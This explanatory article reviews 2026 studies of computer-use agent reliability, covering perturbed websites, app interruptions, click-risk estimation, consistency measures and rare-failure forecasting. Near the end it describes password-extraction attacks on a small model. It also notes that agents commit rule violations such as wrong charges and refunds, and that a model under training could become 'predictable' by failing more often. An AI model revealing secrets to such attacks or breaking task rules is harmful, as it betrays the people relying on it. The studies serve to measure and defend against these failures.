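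The test has 149 tasks on ten websites built for it. The table covers four of the eight models and shows the percentage of checkpoints, or intermediate goals, that each reached.

| Condition | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 61.4 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| Distorted layout | 54.8 | 53.7 | 49.1 | 41.6 |
| Actions fail at random | 54.0 | 51.3 | 45.5 | 47.7 |
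| Pop-ups | 50.3 | 49.0 | 39.8 | 42.3 |
| Double click, announced | 38.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| Double click, unannounced | 33.7 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 28.9 |

The unannounced double click was also the most harmful change for the other four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.6V and Qwen3-VL-235B. Announcing the new rule on the page raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by ten points but barely helped GLM-4.6V, and every model still did far worse than on the undisturbed site.

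Computer science graduate students reached every checkpoint in all conditions. They needed 7.0 steps per task on the undisturbed sites and 7.7 with the unannounced double-click rule, so they worked out the rule almost at once. Under the same rule, the models' averages ranged from 82 to 98 steps out of a maximum of 100, so many runs probably ended because they reached the limit.

People could also handle random failures by simply repeating an action until it worked. Each action failed with a probability of 0.35, so this would take 1/0.65 attempts per action on average and turn 7.0 steps into about 10.8. The students took 10.3 steps. The eight models could also retry, but they lost between 3 and 10 points.

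### Interruptions and ordinary variation

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Android agents on 152 tasks in eight popular apps, interrupting the agents with events such as battery warnings, permission requests and app crashes.

| Model | Without interruptions | With interruptions | Share of earlier successes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
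| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 53.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 39.6% |

The last two models were trained specifically to operate interfaces, yet they succeeded again on the smallest share of the tasks they had completed before. Small size can't be the whole reason, because UI-TARS has 72 billion parameters and did worse than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

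The last column exaggerates the effect of the interruptions. Gemini completed 122 tasks without interruptions and only 90 of those with them, an apparent loss of 32. But it also completed 14 tasks with interruptions that it had failed without them, for a total of 104. An interruption such as a battery warning is unlikely to help, so most of those 14 probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. The same variation must also have turned some successes into failures, so the net loss of 18 tasks is a better estimate of the harm.

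Many agents dealt with an interruption by pressing "Close". Chen and colleagues removed this option in some tests, so the agent had to, for example, install an update before returning to its task. Without that option, the share of previously completed tasks that the Qwen model completed again fell from 96% to 41%, and AgentCPM-GUI's share fell from 82% to 9%.

An agent can also recover from an interruption and then rely on out-of-date information. In one run, GPT-4o reopened a crashed app and returned to the search page. The crash had cleared the search box, but the agent's record of past actions included typing the search term, so it pressed the search button without typing the term again.

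### The best model on ordinary pages

In *LOWAGENT*, Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six websites in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did best on the ordinary pages, with success rates near 80% across the languages and 86.4% in English. When the team added a cookie notice and an advertisement, Gemini's success rate fell below 20%, the largest drop of any model. GPT-6 Luna's success rate fell less, and it did best on the altered pages.

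In this test, the advertisement always lists "Install the app" before "No thanks", and choosing to install ends the task in failure. An agent with a strong habit of following the first link could fail nearly every task even if its other skills were intact. Teaching it to decline such offers might restore much of its score, but it might still fail on a pop-up with a different design.

Changing the language also lowered success rates, even though the websites and tasks stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 85.3% in English and 16.6 points lower in Amharic. The open model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.9% to 6.4%.

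GPT-6 Luna is the newest model in any of these four tests of disturbed interfaces. Monjur and colleagues ran it with reasoning switched off, which may have made it worse at dealing with something unexpected. Their results don't show how well it does with reasoning on, and the strongest current models may do even better.

### Predicting which clicks will miss

An agent that recognised its likely mistakes could stop or ask before a wrong click deleted a file. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to estimate the risk of a wrong click. Its benchmark, ARGUS, gives a model a screenshot and an instruction and checks whether the point the model chooses is on the right element. The study applied 27 methods to four open models on four datasets. Some methods use the model's internal signals, others compare repeated answers, and others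 ask the model how confident it is.

For each model and dataset, the methods were ranked by their AUROC for telling wrong clicks from right ones. The average correlation between rankings was 0.705 over all pairs of open models and datasets. The rankings agreed most when the model stayed the same and only the dataset changed, with a correlation of up to 0.969.

Outsiders usually can't access the internal signals of closed models, so only eight methods could be used with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation between rankings from an open Qwen model and rankings from these three averaged only 0.08 (95% interval −0.22 to 0.37), with the 12 individual correlations ranging from −0.76 to 0.88. These results rule out strong average agreement but not modest agreement, partly because a ranking of eight methods is less stable than one of 27.

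Results varied even among the closed models. On one dataset, asking the model for a confidence score gave an AUROC of 0.97 with Gemini but 0.56 with GPT-5.4 and 0.52 with Claude, barely better than guessing. A developer therefore has to compare the methods again on labelled clicks from the model they will deploy.

Kumar and colleagues also used conformal prediction to draw a circle around each click, sized to contain the centre of the target 90% of the time. For Gemini on screenshots of professional software, the circles contained the centre 88.4% of the time. The team attributes this small shortfall to a mismatch between the calibration and test data.

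The size of the circles is a bigger problem. For the open models on the same screenshots, the radius had to be between 833 and 1,547 pixels. A circle that wide can contain dozens of buttons, so knowing that the right one is probably inside does little to help an agent decide whether to click. Varying the radius with the estimated risk shrank the circles, by 35% in one case, but coverage then depends more on the quality of the risk estimate.

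These figures are for single clicks. If an agent gets each click right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

### Twelve measures of reliability

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones at random. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields to measure such differences. They define twelve measures in four groups, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

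| Group | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs across repeated runs of a task |
| Robustness | accuracy with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions, divided by ordinary accuracy and capped at 1 |
| Predictability | the agent's stated confidence and its actual success, by calibration, AUROC and the Brier score |
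| Safety | how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. With four successes the score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and with three it is 0.04.

The Brier score here is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. When an agent fails, its squared error is 0.81 if it was 90% confident and 0.36 if it was 60% confident.

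The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that committed the most serious kind of violation in one conversation out of 100 would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a separate requirement and leave it out of the overall score, which is the average of the other three groups.

The study covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model tried 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. Over the two years, overall reliability rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks, though accuracy improved much more.

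Results on individual measures were more uneven than the overall score shows. Outcome consistency stayed low, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rate more closely on average. But on GAIA, their confidence was no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the latest models it was worse. The newest models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

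Most models scored close to the maximum for coping with tool faults and changed data formats. Gu and colleagues found the collapses after renaming mainly in models that they or others had fine-tuned on recorded runs, which may explain why the results differ. The format changes were also moderate, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that they cover only some of the changes that agents meet. Rewording the user's instructions caused more trouble than technical faults did, although the latest models generally improved on this too.

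### Objections to the measures

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. This is partly true by arithmetic, since an agent with an average success rate of 95% has an average outcome consistency of at least (1.9 − 1)² = 0.81, however its failures are spread. But at an average success rate of 50%, consistency can be anywhere from 0 to 1. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, and 0 if it has a 50% chance of success on every task. The measure is therefore most informative for agents that still fail often.

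Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that reliability, as they define it, isn't always desirable. A person who asks for story ideas may want a different approach each time. The researchers accept this and suggest leaving out the comparison of action sequences for such work. A bank that has to explain every decision might give that comparison more weight.

An agent that fails every task and always reports zero confidence would have perfect outcome consistency and a perfect Brier score, so these measures make sense only alongside accuracy. Capping robustness at 1 causes a smaller distortion, because an agent's score falls when its accuracy drops by chance under changed conditions but doesn't rise when its accuracy improves by chance.

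The evidence also comes from only two benchmarks, each run with one software framework. Another language model judged the safety violations, and it can make mistakes. The customer service benchmark also had errors in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks. Calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

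### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model do something harmful. A test of a million prompts will probably miss it, but ten billion prompts in use will contain about 100 such cases. Jones and colleagues published a way to forecast such failures in 2025. It gives every test input a risk score that measures how close the model came to failing, then extrapolates from the highest scores. If S(τ) is the share of inputs that score above τ, the method fits a straight line to the highest scores,

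ln S(τ) ≈ aτ + b

and extends it to rarer inputs. For example, if one input in ten scores above 2, one in 100 above 4 and one in 1,000 above 6, the line predicts that one in a million will score above 12.

A forecast of risk based on a test fails if deployment brings a rare kind of input that the test lacked. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried such a forecast on real user prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. They based the risk score on the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models.

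No forecasting method can help if the common inputs contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model to make its own failures easier to forecast:

1. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small group that stands for the test and a large group that stands for later use.
2. They forecast the highest risk scores in the large group from those in the small one.
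3. They adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error, blocking the direct adjustments that would raise a risk score.
4. A further penalty kept the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original.

The block in step 3 matters because a model can also become predictable by failing more often. In a trial without the block and with a fixed split, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

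In the main language experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were especially strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none. A set of 891 prompts, representing later use, had a 94% chance of containing at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, while training the model only to lower its risk scores reduced it less than sixfold. The highest probability of revealing the password also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

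The method had less of an advantage with an agent that moved through a grid with occasional traps. It reduced the error 14-fold, but ordinary training for a higher reward reduced it 15-fold. Correcting both forecasts afterwards with a simple formula raised the reductions to 52-fold for the method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the password game under a distribution shift. They drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks, and the prompts for later use from the other families. The shift raised the untrained model's squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same split reduced the error 58.7-fold, almost the same factor as without the shift. Because the error had started higher, the remaining error was about five times as large as without the shift.

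This training needed samples of the stronger attacks. The final test used the same families of attack with new passwords, so its result is not evidence that the forecast would hold for a kind of attack nobody had collected. The largest model trained had 8 billion parameters. In early runs on the toxic prompts, the training ruined the models' ordinary replies. A gentler version avoided this but reduced the forecast error only about threefold on those prompts.
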